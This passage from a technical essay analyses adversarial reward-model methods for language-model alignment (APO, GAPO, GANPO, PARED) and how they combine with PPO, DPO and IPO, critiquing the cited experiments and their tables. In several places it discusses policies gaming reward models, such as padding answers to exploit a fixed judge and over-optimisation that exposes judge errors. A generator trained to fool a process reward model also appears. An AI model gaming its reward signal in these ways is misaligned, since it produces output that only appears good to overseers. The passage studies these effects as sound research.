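| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1 / 54.2 / 15.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result without self-play to overfitting to the opponent. A policy that trains against one opponent learns to beat that opponent, much as a policy under PPO learns to satisfy one reward model. General ability improved less, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rising from 33.2 to 34.0 on the average of six difficult benchmarks over four rounds.

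### How defenders of adversarial training can reply

The obvious objection to new labels is their cost. *Indirect Online Preference Optimization via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains two language models against each other, one towards the preferred answers and the other towards the rejected ones. It claims to shorten each cycle of model improvement from months to one week without additional annotation.

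How much this matters depends on who does the labelling. In the D2PO experiment, 500 labels from GPT-4 cost $60. At that price, 20,000 would cost $2,400, which is little for a company that trains language models. Waiting for people is a bigger obstacle. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels mean more than 300 pauses, which would add 13 days if each took an hour. Gold answers avoid these pauses, but Miao and colleagues note that expert demonstrations are also expensive and don't cover the full range of human preferences.

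Gold answers also weaken the argument from information, because the game's training data includes $G$. Ordinary reward-model training uses only $D$, so a game with gold answers can capture more information about people's preferences than the usual pipeline does. The inequality applies fully only to games played on the old preference pairs alone.

*CoRe* (2026), which trains video generators, uses real videos in a similar role. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos kept growing with a fixed reward model, but stayed near zero when the reward model was trained alongside the generator. A reward model that cannot tell good videos from bad ones would also produce a small gap, so the gap does not by itself show that the generated videos are good. *CoRe* acknowledges this and adds a term that compares the videos' features directly.

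Policies can still exploit a fixed judge when they compete under it. If the preference model favours padded answers, the equilibrium policy will pad its answers, because a policy that didn't would lose to one that did. Magnetic Preference Optimization also keeps moving its reference policy, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage, but not how far it ends up from the text the judge was trained on. The safety scores were still improving after three rounds, so the experiment shows no sign of this exploitation, but it may not have run long enough for it to appear.

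Developers could also combine the approaches. APO's preference term accepts any labelled pairs, so in each round the reward model could learn from a small batch of new labels which of the policy's own answers people prefer. The gold answers would supply training pairs between batches.

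## What compatibility with PPO, DPO and IPO amounts to

A claim that an adversarial method is compatible with PPO, DPO or IPO can mean that the two can be combined in theory, that someone has run them together, or that the combination did better than the ordinary method. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* lists PPO, DPO, rejection sampling and RRHF as methods for the policy step of APO. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of several answers. RRHF does this too, and adds a penalty whenever the policy gives a lower-scoring answer a higher probability than a higher-scoring one.

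Cheng and colleagues tested DPO, rejection sampling and RRHF, and all three produced higher-scoring policies with APO's reward model than with an ordinary one. They did not run PPO because generating answers throughout training was too slow for their computing budget, and they acknowledge that PPO results would have made the experiments more solid. They never mention IPO as a policy step, and they cite Azar and colleagues, who proposed it, only for the general ΨPO objective.

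The results with DPO may not carry over to PPO. With DPO, the policy trains on answers that the reward model scored at the start of the round, so new answers that the reward model overrates can't enter training until the next round. PPO generates and scores new answers at every step, so the policy can move much further from the answers the reward model last trained on. An adaptive reward model then has more to correct, but the policy also has more time to exploit it between updates.

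### Scores, labels and loss terms

An adversary can affect the policy in three ways. The first is in PPO and GRPO, where it scores each new answer and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A larger lead in score over another answer justifies a larger move away from the reference policy.

In DPO and IPO, the adversarial reward model can label the training pairs. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model ranks two of them, and the policy trains on that pair as if a person had labelled it. The policy's loss function stays the same.

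The adversary can also appear as an extra term in the policy's loss. In RPO, this is the imitation term that remains after solving for the worst-case reward. GANPO, described below, keeps its adversary and trains it alongside the policy.

The boundary between scores and labels is not sharp. Sun and colleagues describe a family of losses that fit the gap between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. The policy can then learn from the size of the difference without a reinforcement learning algorithm. They also show that one version, which uses a squared error and several freshly sampled answers per prompt, has the same gradient as RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the others.

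### DPO with a reward model

DPO is attractive mainly because it needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling, but within APO it needs both. In the APO experiments, the reward model scored 264,000 of the policy's answers, four per prompt, before DPO began. This is still simpler than PPO, because sampling happens once per round and no value model is required. An appendix to the paper describes APO as suitable for most alignment methods "requiring reward models", but DPO in its original form does not require one.

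Cheng and colleagues do not specify how they turned four scored answers into pairs for DPO, and the instructions published with the code for *Adversarial Preference Optimization* cover only rejection sampling. A developer could use all six possible pairs, or only the best answer paired with the worst. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen one.

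The choice of which answers to train on affects how much the adversarial reward model influences the policy. Suppose it ranks four answers in the same order as the ordinary reward model, but with the middle two swapped. If DPO trains on all six pairs, the swap changes one label. The swap has no effect if DPO trains only on the best answer against the worst, or if rejection sampling is used instead.

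It also matters which version of the policy writes the answers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) studies a different game, in which one model writes attacks and another learns to respond safely. It uses online DPO, where new pairs arrive throughout training. The responding model became safer when a moving average of its past parameters, rather than its latest parameters, generated the answers. The researchers suggest that training on the latest model's answers can overfit to recent changes. APO takes its answers from the policy at the start of each round, so it already has some delay, but nobody has tested whether that delay is a good length.

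### What an overconfident reward model does to the policy

A reward model predicts a probability $p$ that one answer beats another. A developer can use this prediction as a soft label, which counts the pair as a win for one answer with weight $p$ and for the other with weight $1-p$. For DPO the loss is then

$$-\,p\log\sigma(\beta\delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Sun and colleagues list this loss under the name cDPO. It is lowest at $\delta=\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Weighting IPO's squared loss in the same way gives a best gap of $\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$. These are the targets that a divided human vote would produce, with the reward model's prediction in place of the vote.

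A hard label records only the predicted winner, whether the prediction is 51% or 99%. At $\beta=0.1$ the best gaps are:

| Predicted preference | PPO, or DPO with soft labels | IPO with soft labels | DPO with hard labels | IPO with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −2.0 | −0.5 | −∞ | −5 |
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 | ∞ | 5 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 | ∞ | 5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 | ∞ | 5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | ∞ | 5 |

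PPO shares a column with soft-label DPO because its optimal gap is the score difference divided by $\beta$, and the score difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Suppose people prefer an answer 70% of the time, but an overconfident reward model predicts 90%. Under PPO or soft-label DPO, the target gap rises from 8.5 to 22.0, so the optimal policy would multiply the reference policy's odds of that answer by 3.5 billion instead of about 4,800. Under IPO, the gap rises from 2 to 4, so the factor is 55 instead of 7, and no prediction can push the gap beyond 5. A short training run may stop well before any of these optima, but an overconfident reward model still makes the policy's training signal too strong.

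Relative changes are a fairer comparison than absolute ones, because the same $\beta$ restrains the policy less in DPO than in IPO. When the predicted probability rises from 70% to 90%, DPO's target grows by a factor of 2.6 and IPO's by a factor of 2. From 90% to 99%, the factors are 2.1 and 1.2. IPO with soft labels therefore protects mainly against predictions close to certainty, and less against moderate overconfidence. The constant $\eta$ in Sun and colleagues' losses could also shrink the score differences, but it shrinks them all in the same proportion, so it cannot correct a reward model that is overconfident about only some answers.

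With hard labels, the reward model's overconfidence makes no difference, and the adversary affects the policy only when it changes which answer ranks higher. But hard labels exaggerate small changes near 50%. If the prediction for a pair falls from 55% to 45%, IPO's target moves ten times as far with hard labels as with soft ones.

Rejection sampling and RRHF use only the order of the scores, and so does DPO with hard labels, its usual form. If Cheng and colleagues used hard labels for DPO, none of their three policy steps would have exposed the harm an overconfident reward model can do. APO's reward model was less well calibrated than the ordinary one, and PPO would have passed any overconfidence in it on to the policy. Poor calibration alone cannot explain why their continuously trained reward model failed in the third round, because the policy step there was rejection sampling. More likely,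 that reward model had become worse at picking the best of the policy's answers.

Human labels can help correct a biased judge. Xia and colleagues take human-labelled pairs and calculate how much the DPO loss changes on average when the judge's label replaces the human one. They then subtract that average from the loss on the judge's other labels. For IPO they use the judge's preference probabilities directly and correct the estimated win rate in a similar way. Their judge is a fixed language model, but an adversarial reward model could take its place.

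The correction has to weight each human-labelled pair by how likely its answers are under the policy the correction is for. These weights can become very large for long answers, so a few pairs can dominate the estimate. The method would therefore work best with some human labels on answers like the policy's current ones, but APO is designed to work without such labels.

### A change in scores that leaves the policy unaffected

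An adversary can succeed at its own task and still teach the policy nothing. Suppose that it lowers the score of every answer that the policy might give to a prompt by the same amount $c$. The optimal policy under a KL penalty becomes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-c)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')-c)/\beta}}
=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}},$$

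because the factor $e^{-c/\beta}$ appears above and below the line. The difference between any two of the policy's answers also stays the same, so every hard or soft label on a pair is unchanged. The amount $c$ can even vary from prompt to prompt.

For example, suppose the gold answer scores 1.0 and the policy's four answers score 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The average adversarial loss is 0.56, and the reward model wrongly ranks one of the policy's answers above the gold one. If the reward model lowers all four scores by 3, it ranks the gold answer above all of them and its loss falls to 0.04. But rejection sampling still selects the same answer, DPO and IPO train on the same pairs with the same labels, and the PPO objective has the same solution.

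Strictly, the optimal policy stays the same only if the shift applies to every possible answer, and here the gold answer keeps its score. The exact optimum would therefore give the gold answer more probability. But PPO and DPO learn only from answers the policy has sampled, and a policy almost never writes a long gold answer word for word. The shift may also affect PPO's updates for a while, because its value model still predicts the old scores and every new answer scores lower than predicted. This effect doesn't indicate which answer is better, and it fades as the value model adjusts.

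So the adversary can help only by changing the differences in reward among the policy's own answers. Suppose gold answers tend to give reasons for their advice, and one of the policy's four answers does too. A reward model that learns to recognise gold answers by their reasons will raise this answer's score relative to the other three, and the policy will learn from the change.

The algorithms also respond to different changes in the reward model's scores. PPO responds to any change in the differences between scores. GRPO divides those differences by the group's standard deviation, so only their relative sizes matter, and doubling every score has no effect. Hard-label DPO, hard-label IPO and rejection sampling respond only to changes in the order of the scores. An improvement in the reward model that helps one of these methods may therefore not help another.

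One could test APO's adversary directly by having the ordinary and adversarial reward models score the same sets of four answers, counting how often they pick different best answers, and asking people which pick they prefer. The accuracy figures Cheng and colleagues report don't measure how often the adversary changed what the policy learned.

### APO's claimed relation to ΨPO

ΨPO is the closest that *Adversarial Preference Optimization* comes to IPO. Cheng and colleagues claim that their adversarial reward-model loss is a special case of it. Let

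$$a=r_\phi(x,y_\pi)-r_\phi(x,y_{\text{gold}})$$

be the score of the policy's answer minus that of the gold answer. They take the gold answers as ΨPO's comparison policy $\mu$, use the logarithm as $\Psi$, and estimate the chance that the policy's answer wins as $\sigma(a)$. ΨPO's objective is then the average of $\log\sigma(a)$, apart from the KL penalty. They describe this as exactly the adversarial loss, but that loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(-a)$.

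Both $\log\sigma(a)$ and $-\log\sigma(-a)$ rise with $a$, but their slopes are $1-\sigma(a)$ and $\sigma(a)$ respectively. At $a=-2$, where the gold answer leads by 2, the slopes are 0.88 and 0.12.

Generative adversarial networks have the same two variants. Let $D=\sigma(a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real. The generator can either minimise $\log(1-D)$, as in the original min-max game, or maximise $\log D$. Minimising $\log(1-D)$ is the same as maximising $-\log\sigma(-a)$, and its gradient nearly vanishes when the discriminator easily rejects the samples. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended maximising $\log D$ early in training, when the samples are still poor.

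The difference is just as important for the reward model. APO's loss concentrates training on the reward model's mistakes, whereas minimising $\log\sigma(a)$ would give most weight to pairs it already ranks correctly. As the gold answer's lead grew, a pair's weight would approach 1, and the loss would behave like the plain difference of averages, which did worse in APO's ablation.

The claim also confuses training the policy with training the reward model. ΨPO trains the policy with human preferences held fixed, whereas the adversarial loss trains the reward model with the policy held fixed. APO's policy step is equivalent to ΨPO with the reward model's predictions in place of human preferences if $\Psi$ is the log-odds, the choice that leads to PPO and DPO, because then $\Psi(\sigma(a))=a$.

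IPO needs the identity function instead, so the policy's reward would be $\sigma(a)$ itself, the predicted chance of beating the gold answer. The table shows how much a small increase in an answer's score adds to the policy's objective under each choice of $\Psi$:

| Policy's score minus gold score | Log-odds (PPO, DPO) | Logarithm | Identity (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
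| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

This creates an exception to the result about equal shifts. If the policy's answers score level with the gold answer and the adversary lowers them all by 4 points, a small difference between two of them counts only about a fourteenth as much under IPO. All of them are now almost certain to lose to the gold answer, so improving one hardly changes its chance of winning. IPO with gold answers as the opponent would lose its training signal when the adversary is most successful. IPO on pairs of the policy's own answers avoids this, because a shared shift cancels within each pair.

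### Adversarial reward models with PPO

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct later test with PPO in *GAPO*. Their method, generative adversarial policy optimisation, trains a policy to obey constraints in the prompt, such as using every listed fact about a product and adding no others. They change a constraint in the prompt, or insert a conflicting one, so that the original answer no longer fits, rather than collecting worse answers.

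The reward model is a classifier that takes a prompt and an answer as input. It first trains on answers paired with their original prompts, marked as matching, and with altered prompts, marked as not matching. The adversarial phase then alternates between training the classifier and training the policy. The classifier's training data now also includes the policy's new answers to the original prompts, all marked as wrong. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, with the classifier supplying the reward.

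The original answers are the gold answers, and the altered prompts fill the role of APO's preference term by teaching the classifier what the constraints mean. As in APO, the policy's answer counts as worse even if it meets every constraint.

Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on product descriptions and on an extended version of IFEval, a set of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. GPT-4o and human evaluators also scored the product descriptions:

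| Training | IFEval | Products, GPT-4o | Products, human evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 75.4 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.6 | 60% |
| DPO | 33.3% | 5.4 | 0% |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 75.6% | 89.7 | 81% |
| GAPO | 83.9% | 90.2 | 89% |

GAPO beat PPO on every measure, though the two were almost equal in GPT-4o's evaluation. The IFEval percentages correspond to GAPO meeting 151 of 180 constraints, and PPO 136, across 108 prompts. GAPO's lead there is probably real, but the sample is small.

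It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from adversarial training. The paper's comparison of training data lists a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model for PPO and a 0.4-billion-parameter Longformer for GAPO. Longformer is an encoder, so it can relate every part of the prompt to every part of the answer in both directions, which Gu and colleagues argue suits the task. They also refer to both PPO and GAPO as encoder-based, however, so the listing may be wrong. If the two reward models did differ, the experiment changed both the reward model and the way it was trained. Running PPO with GAPO's own classifier, frozen after its initial training, would isolate the effect of the adversarial step.

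When the judge was a Longformer, the same type of model as GAPO's reward model, GAPO's lead on product descriptions was 2.1 points with 2,000 training examples, 6.2 with 4,000 and 6.0 with 6,600. The two models may favour the same outputs, so the near-tie with GPT-4o as the judge deserves at least as much weight.

DPO's collapse is weak evidence about DPO in general. The $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel only between answers to the same prompt, and these data pair one answer with two prompts. If the DPO baseline was trained on such pairs, the loss was applied to a problem it was not designed for.

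*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses PPO on both sides. A generator learns to write faulty solution steps that the reward model accepts, and the reward model learns to detect them. Ordinary gradient steps can circle around the equilibrium of such a game. In the simplest case, one player changes $x$ to lower the product $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to raise it. After 200 simultaneous steps of size 0.1, they are 2.7 times as far from the equilibrium at zero as when they started. The method therefore uses

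$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\big(2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})\big),$$

where $z_t$ is a player's parameters, $F$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. Counting the current gradient twice and subtracting the previous one anticipates the opponent's movement and damps the circling. Penalties on KL divergence and rewards for entropy add further stability. The generator in this game is an attacker, though, so the experiment shows that PPO can run the game and says less about whether the game improves a policy that people would use.

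*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a separate attacker may be unnecessary. Once a policy has begun to over-optimise its reward model, an update that raises the expected reward also raises, under local conditions, the reward model's loss on the policy's answers. Ordinary reward maximisation then produces the hard examples needed to train the reward model. In the minimax formulation, the policy is trained under a KL penalty to produce answers that expose the reward model's errors, and the reward model is trained to reduce its ranking and calibration errors on those answers. Such a method still needs a reliable source of feedback on the new answers, because finding a hard example does not supply its correct label.

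### GANPO: an adversary in the loss function

GANPO (generative adversarial network preference optimisation) adds an adversary to DPO without scoring or sampling any new answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* that the KL penalty compares the probabilities of words, so two greetings with the same meaning can count as far apart, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" count as close. They instead compare internal representations, the vectors that the model's last layer computes while reading a text.

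For each preference pair, the policy and the reference policy both read the preferred and the rejected answer, which gives four sets of vectors. One discriminator learns to tell the two models' representations of the preferred answer apart, and another does the same for the rejected answer. The policy trains to make this harder. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},$$

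with $\lambda=1$ in the experiments. The vectors are continuous, unlike words, so gradients flow from the discriminators straight into the policy and no reinforcement learning is needed.

Each discriminator also learns to rank representations. For preferred answers, it ranks the reference policy's representation highest, then the policy's, then the reference policy's representation of the rejected answer. For rejected answers, it reverses the order, ranking the reference policy's representation of the rejected answer highest. The loss compares each score with the batch average of the other group. Jiang and colleagues use this loss because it is more stable than the standard GAN loss.

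GANPO's purpose is therefore almost the opposite of APO's. APO's adversary pushes the policy towards gold answers that are better than its own, whereas GANPO's keeps the policy near its starting point, as the KL penalty does. Jiang and colleagues considered using a stronger teacher's representations as the target, but argue that these would differ so much from the policy's that the discriminators would separate them by superficial style and stop giving useful feedback. Using the reference policy's representations instead means that the policy may inherit any defects in them.

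They trained Gemma2-2B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses length-averaged log-probabilities and no reference policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model and loss | Without GANPO | With GANPO | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 27.8% | 29.7% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 32.3% | 33.9% | 5% |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 36.0% | 36.7% | 50% |
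| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 48.3% | 50.5% | 34% |

The four gains range from only 0.7 to 2.2 points. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points, so any single gain could be due to chance. Answer lengths barely changed. On tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, DPO with and without GANPO differed by less than half a point. SimPO's overhead is larger, probably because GANPO brings back the reference policy that SimPO removed.

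The gain depended on the discriminator's design. With the Gemma model and DPO, a small transformer that reads the whole sequence raised the win rate to 29.7%. A simpler discriminator reached 27.5%, and a fixed squared-error penalty between representations reached 27.0%, both slightly below plain DPO.

GANPO helped more when sampling was more random. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses each word, from 0 to 1 lowered the DPO policy's accuracy on IFEval by almost 20 points and the GANPO policy's by less. At temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, the discriminator's scores for the policy's answers also correlated with those of a strong reward model at 0.59 and 0.52, compared with 0.14 and −0.50 for a reward model trained on the same preference data. Answers at such temperatures are often incoherent, so the discriminator may mainly be detecting incoherence. In that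 case, it would be good at catching broken answers but worse at judging which of two fluent answers people prefer.

### Which combinations have been tested

The experiments cover DPO better than PPO, and leave out IPO:

| Method | PPO | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO | Proposed, not run | Run, higher scores | Not proposed |
| GAPO | Run, ahead of a fixed reward model that may have been of a different type | Baseline only | Not run |
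| Reward model repaired with steered answers | Run, slightly less harmful answers | Run, slightly less harmful answers | Not run |
| RPO | Not run | Built into the loss, slightly ahead | Not run |
| SPAC | Not run | Built into the loss, ahead on benchmarks | Not run |
| GANPO | Not run | Run, 1.5 to 1.9 points ahead | Not run |

Pathmanathan and Huang finished repairing their reward model before training the final policy. Tamber and colleagues likewise used finished reward models for reinforcement learning. These results show that a repaired reward model can work with standard algorithms, but not what happens when the reward model changes while PPO is running. GAD and Cooper test such changes, but with GRPO rather than PPO.

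None of the experiments described so far combines IPO with a reward model that trains against the policy. The combination is mechanically possible, since Xu and colleagues trained IPO on fresh pairs labelled by a fixed reward model. A test could replace that fixed model with an adversarial one, using hard labels in one run and soft labels in another. Hard-label DPO and IPO should both improve if the adversarial model's main benefit is a better ranking. If its main fault is overconfidence near certainty, soft-label IPO should degrade less than soft-label DPO or PPO.

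## Whether the adversarial step beats plain training, and for how many rounds

An adversarial method needs extra computation and, in APO's case, a set of gold answers. It is worth using only if it produces a better policy than plain training with the same resources. The evidence for APO comes from the experiments in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, which date from 2023 and 2024 and use 7-billion-parameter models.

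### One round of APO against one round of plain training

Cheng and colleagues started from two policies: Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Alpaca2, their own equivalent built from LLaMA 2. They trained the plain reward model only on the human preference pairs for 20,000 Helpful and Harmless prompts, and trained APO's reward model on the gold answers to those prompts as well. They then used each reward model to score the policy's answers to the other 66,000 prompts, and trained the policy on the scored answers with rejection sampling, RRHF or DPO.

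Two other reward models scored the trained policies on the test prompts. The narrower one had learned from all 86,000 human comparisons in the training data, and the broader one from two further preference datasets as well. The average scores after one round were:

| Policy and method | Broader test model, plain | Broader test model, APO | Narrower test model, plain | Narrower test model, APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
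| Alpaca, rejection sampling | 1.546 | 1.610 | 1.204 | 1.251 |
| Alpaca, RRHF | 1.719 | 1.988 | 1.338 | 1.543 |
| Alpaca, DPO | 2.345 | 2.614 | 1.842 | 1.916 |
| Alpaca2, rejection sampling | 1.582 | 1.623 | 1.231 | 1.267 |
| Alpaca2, RRHF | 2.201 | 2.302 | 1.746 | 1.813 |
| Alpaca2, DPO | 2.445 | 2.633 | 1.921 | 2.085 |

APO scores higher than the plain method in all twelve comparisons, but it adds much less than the plain method does. On the broader test model, plain DPO raised Alpaca2's score by 1.17 (from 1.272), and APO added 0.19. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.19 corresponds to a preference of about 55%, and APO's lead of 0.04 with rejection sampling corresponds to 51%.

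Cheng and colleagues also compared the trained versions of Alpaca2 with the untrained one. GPT-4 was evidently the judge, since the human evaluation covered only 100 prompts. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses, and the last column counts a tie as half a win:

| Method | Plain | APO | Gain from APO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 35.8 / 43.3 / 20.9 | 36.4 / 42.2 / 21.4 | 0.1 points |
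| RRHF | 62.8 / 27.0 / 10.2 | 69.6 / 20.8 / 9.5 | 3.8 points |
| DPO | 68.9 / 16.2 / 14.9 | 74.2 / 10.9 / 14.9 | 2.7 points |

With DPO, APO raised the win rate against the starting model from 68.86% to 74.22%, while the loss rate stayed at 14.9%. With rejection sampling, the gain is well within the sampling error.

Cheng and colleagues also report that GPT-4 and human annotators both preferred the APO version of Alpaca2 to the plain version in direct comparisons. With 100 prompts, a preference share near one half has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points, so the human evaluation could detect only a large advantage.

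All of these measurements are connected to the training. The test reward models start from LLaMA-7B, as the training reward models do, and both sets of training data include the same 20,000 preference pairs. If the reward models share a flaw, a policy that exploits it gets a higher test score. GPT-4 wrote most of the gold answers and also judged the results, so a policy that had only picked up GPT-4's style could win more often. The broader test model might also have a bias towards that style, because one of its extra datasets was built with GPT-4. For Alpaca with DPO, APO's gain was 0.27 on the broader test model and only 0.07 on the narrower one. The other five comparisons show no such gap, so this bias is unlikely to explain the results in general.

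The judging instructions call for "abundant" information, which may favour long answers, and the published tables don't give answer lengths. The tables also pool the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, so they wouldn't show whether a policy had improved on one set and got worse on the other. That could have happened if the policy had learned to refuse more often from the stock refusals among the gold answers.

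### Why the first round is not yet adversarial

In the first round, APO trains its reward model on answers from a policy that has not changed yet, then keeps the reward model fixed while the policy trains. Cheng and colleagues ran RRHF and DPO for this one round only, so those experiments compare two fixed reward models, one of which had more training data. The results show that gold answers can improve a reward model, but not that repeating the adversarial rounds helps.

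The reward models' own results point the same way. The accuracies below are for the human test pairs, and APO's reward model starts afresh each round:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Plain, trained further on the same pairs | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| APO, round 1 | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| APO, round 2 | 67.07% | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | 67.56% | 0.031 |
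| Trained on all 86,000 human comparisons | 72.34% | 0.010 |

APO improved the reward model's accuracy by 4.5 points over three rounds, but 3.7 of those points came in the first round, before the policy had changed. The later two rounds added 0.8 points, which is about the sampling error of a single accuracy figure. On a separate set of 10,000 validation pairs, the first round added 2.8 points and the later two added 0.8 in total. If adapting to the policy makes the reward model better, little of that benefit appears in these tests, which contain none of the policy's own answers.

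APO's gain came from combining the human preference pairs with the adversarial pairs. Further training on the human pairs alone added only half a point of accuracy and doubled the calibration error, while training on the adversarial pairs without the preference term reached only 56.6% accuracy.

It is unclear which part of the new data helped, because the plain reward model never saw a gold answer. A useful control would have trained it on gold answers paired with the rejected answers already in the dataset, without any answers from the policy. If that had given the same accuracy, the policy's answers would have added nothing that the test could detect.

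The 66,000 policy prompts also had human labels, which the experimenters withheld from the reward models used for training. Adding those labels (last row of the table) raised accuracy by 9.3 points over the plain reward model and lowered the calibration error. The 20,000 gold answers therefore gave about half the accuracy gain of the 66,000 human comparisons, with worse calibration.

APO also used more computation than plain training. In one round, the policy generated 80,000 extra answers to train the reward model, on top of the 264,000 that both versions needed, and the reward model trained on five times as many pairs. Nobody tested whether plain training would have matched APO given a similar increase in computation, for example by scoring more answers to each prompt.

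### Using the gold answers for fine-tuning

The simplest use of gold answers is to fine-tune the policy on them. Cheng and colleagues tested this too, on the same 20,000 answers:

| Training | Alpaca, broader / narrower | Alpaca2, broader / narrower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.246 / 0.922 | 1.272 / 0.989 |
| Fine-tuning on gold answers | 2.179 / 1.670 | 2.310 / 1.696 |
| RRHF with APO | 1.988 / 1.543 | 2.302 / 1.813 |
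| DPO with plain reward model | 2.345 / 1.842 | 2.445 / 1.921 |
| DPO with APO | 2.614 / 1.916 | 2.633 / 2.085 |

The APO paper concludes that gold answers are more effective in APO than in fine-tuning, because the APO versions of RRHF and DPO score higher than fine-tuning. This is mostly wrong for RRHF, since fine-tuning beat its APO version on three of the four scores. The APO version of DPO did score higher, but plain DPO already beat fine-tuning without using any gold answers. Plain DPO accounts for 38% to 70% of the APO version's lead over fine-tuning, depending on the policy and the test model.

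The experiment does not test the obvious control of fine-tuning on the gold answers and then running DPO with the plain reward model, which would use the same gold answers and human labels as APO but no adversary. Fine-tuning alone raised the broader score by about 0.9 for Alpaca and 1.0 for Alpaca2, while APO added 0.27 and 0.19 to DPO. The gains from fine-tuning and DPO would not simply add up, because the two methods probably correct some of the same faults. But if even a quarter of the fine-tuning gain remained after DPO, the combination would roughly match APO. Without this control, APO's results do not show that the gold answers are more useful for training the reward model than for training the policy.

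### Three rounds of rejection sampling

Only rejection sampling ran for three rounds, and APO's lead over the plain version widened with each round. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the gains accumulate. Repeated adversarial updates to the reward model could explain the widening, but so could using a better fixed reward model three times. The round-one reward model was already 3.7 points more accurate than the plain one. If it selects slightly better answers, a policy trained on them for three rounds will move further ahead each time, even if the reward model never changes again.

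A run that kept the round-one reward model frozen for all three rounds would separate the two explanations. If updating the reward model each round gave better results, the difference would show how much the continued adversarial training adds. This comparison matters more than the one with plain rejection sampling, because a developer who already has gold answers can train the better reward model once without updating it again.

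For the continuously trained reward model, accuracy on the human test pairs was a poor guide to whether the policy would improve. This reward model gave the best policy of all in the second round, when its accuracy was 63.6% and its calibration error 0.087, compared with 67.1% and 0.025 for the fresh reward model. A developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. In the third round its accuracy rose slightly, to 64.2%, but it failed to improve the policy. Its calibration was poor in both rounds, so that would not have clearly signalled the failure either.

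Continued training may have made the reward model very sensitive to the difference between gold answers and the policy's. This would have helped at first, but later led it to rely on traits that have little to do with quality. The experiment can't confirm this explanation. It also doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs, so the second-round lead may have been luck.

Three rounds are too few to show where APO's benefit ends. The policy's learning rate also fell each round, from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ and then $9\times10^{-7}$, so the policy moved less in the later rounds and the reward model had less distribution shift to correct for. A policy trained at a constant learning rate might have gained more from an updated reward model, or become unstable sooner.

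### A later test with the same gold answers

Searches have found no independent replication of these experiments and no later results table that includes APO as a baseline. *Indirect Online Preference Optimization via Reinforcement Learning* discusses APO as earlier work but leaves it out of the baselines, which are fine-tuning, DPO, IPO and two other preference losses.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) comes closest to the missing control. It gives DPO and an adversarial method, PARED (projected alignment reward estimated from demonstrations), the same gold answers after the same fine-tuning. PARED uses no preference labels, so it is closer to adversarial imitation than to APO.

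PARED's discriminator scores an answer from eight numbers rather than from its text. These are ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, five proportions that describe the answer's topics, and the answer's length. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products estimates the probability $D$ that the answer is gold, and the policy's reward is $\log D$. The discriminator has 45 parameters, compared with 7 billion in APO's reward model.

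OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 gold answers to prompts from the Helpful and Harmless data, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator. PARED used GRPO to update two policies, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, both already trained to follow instructions. The DPO baseline trained on pairs that ranked the gold answer above a saved answer from a policy. Another baseline used the average of the two Gemma ratings as the reward instead of a discriminator.

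Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy with its original model on 400 prompts per audience, in both orders. The table gives the share of wins, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on gold answers | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Ratings as reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
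| Fine-tuning, then ratings as reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
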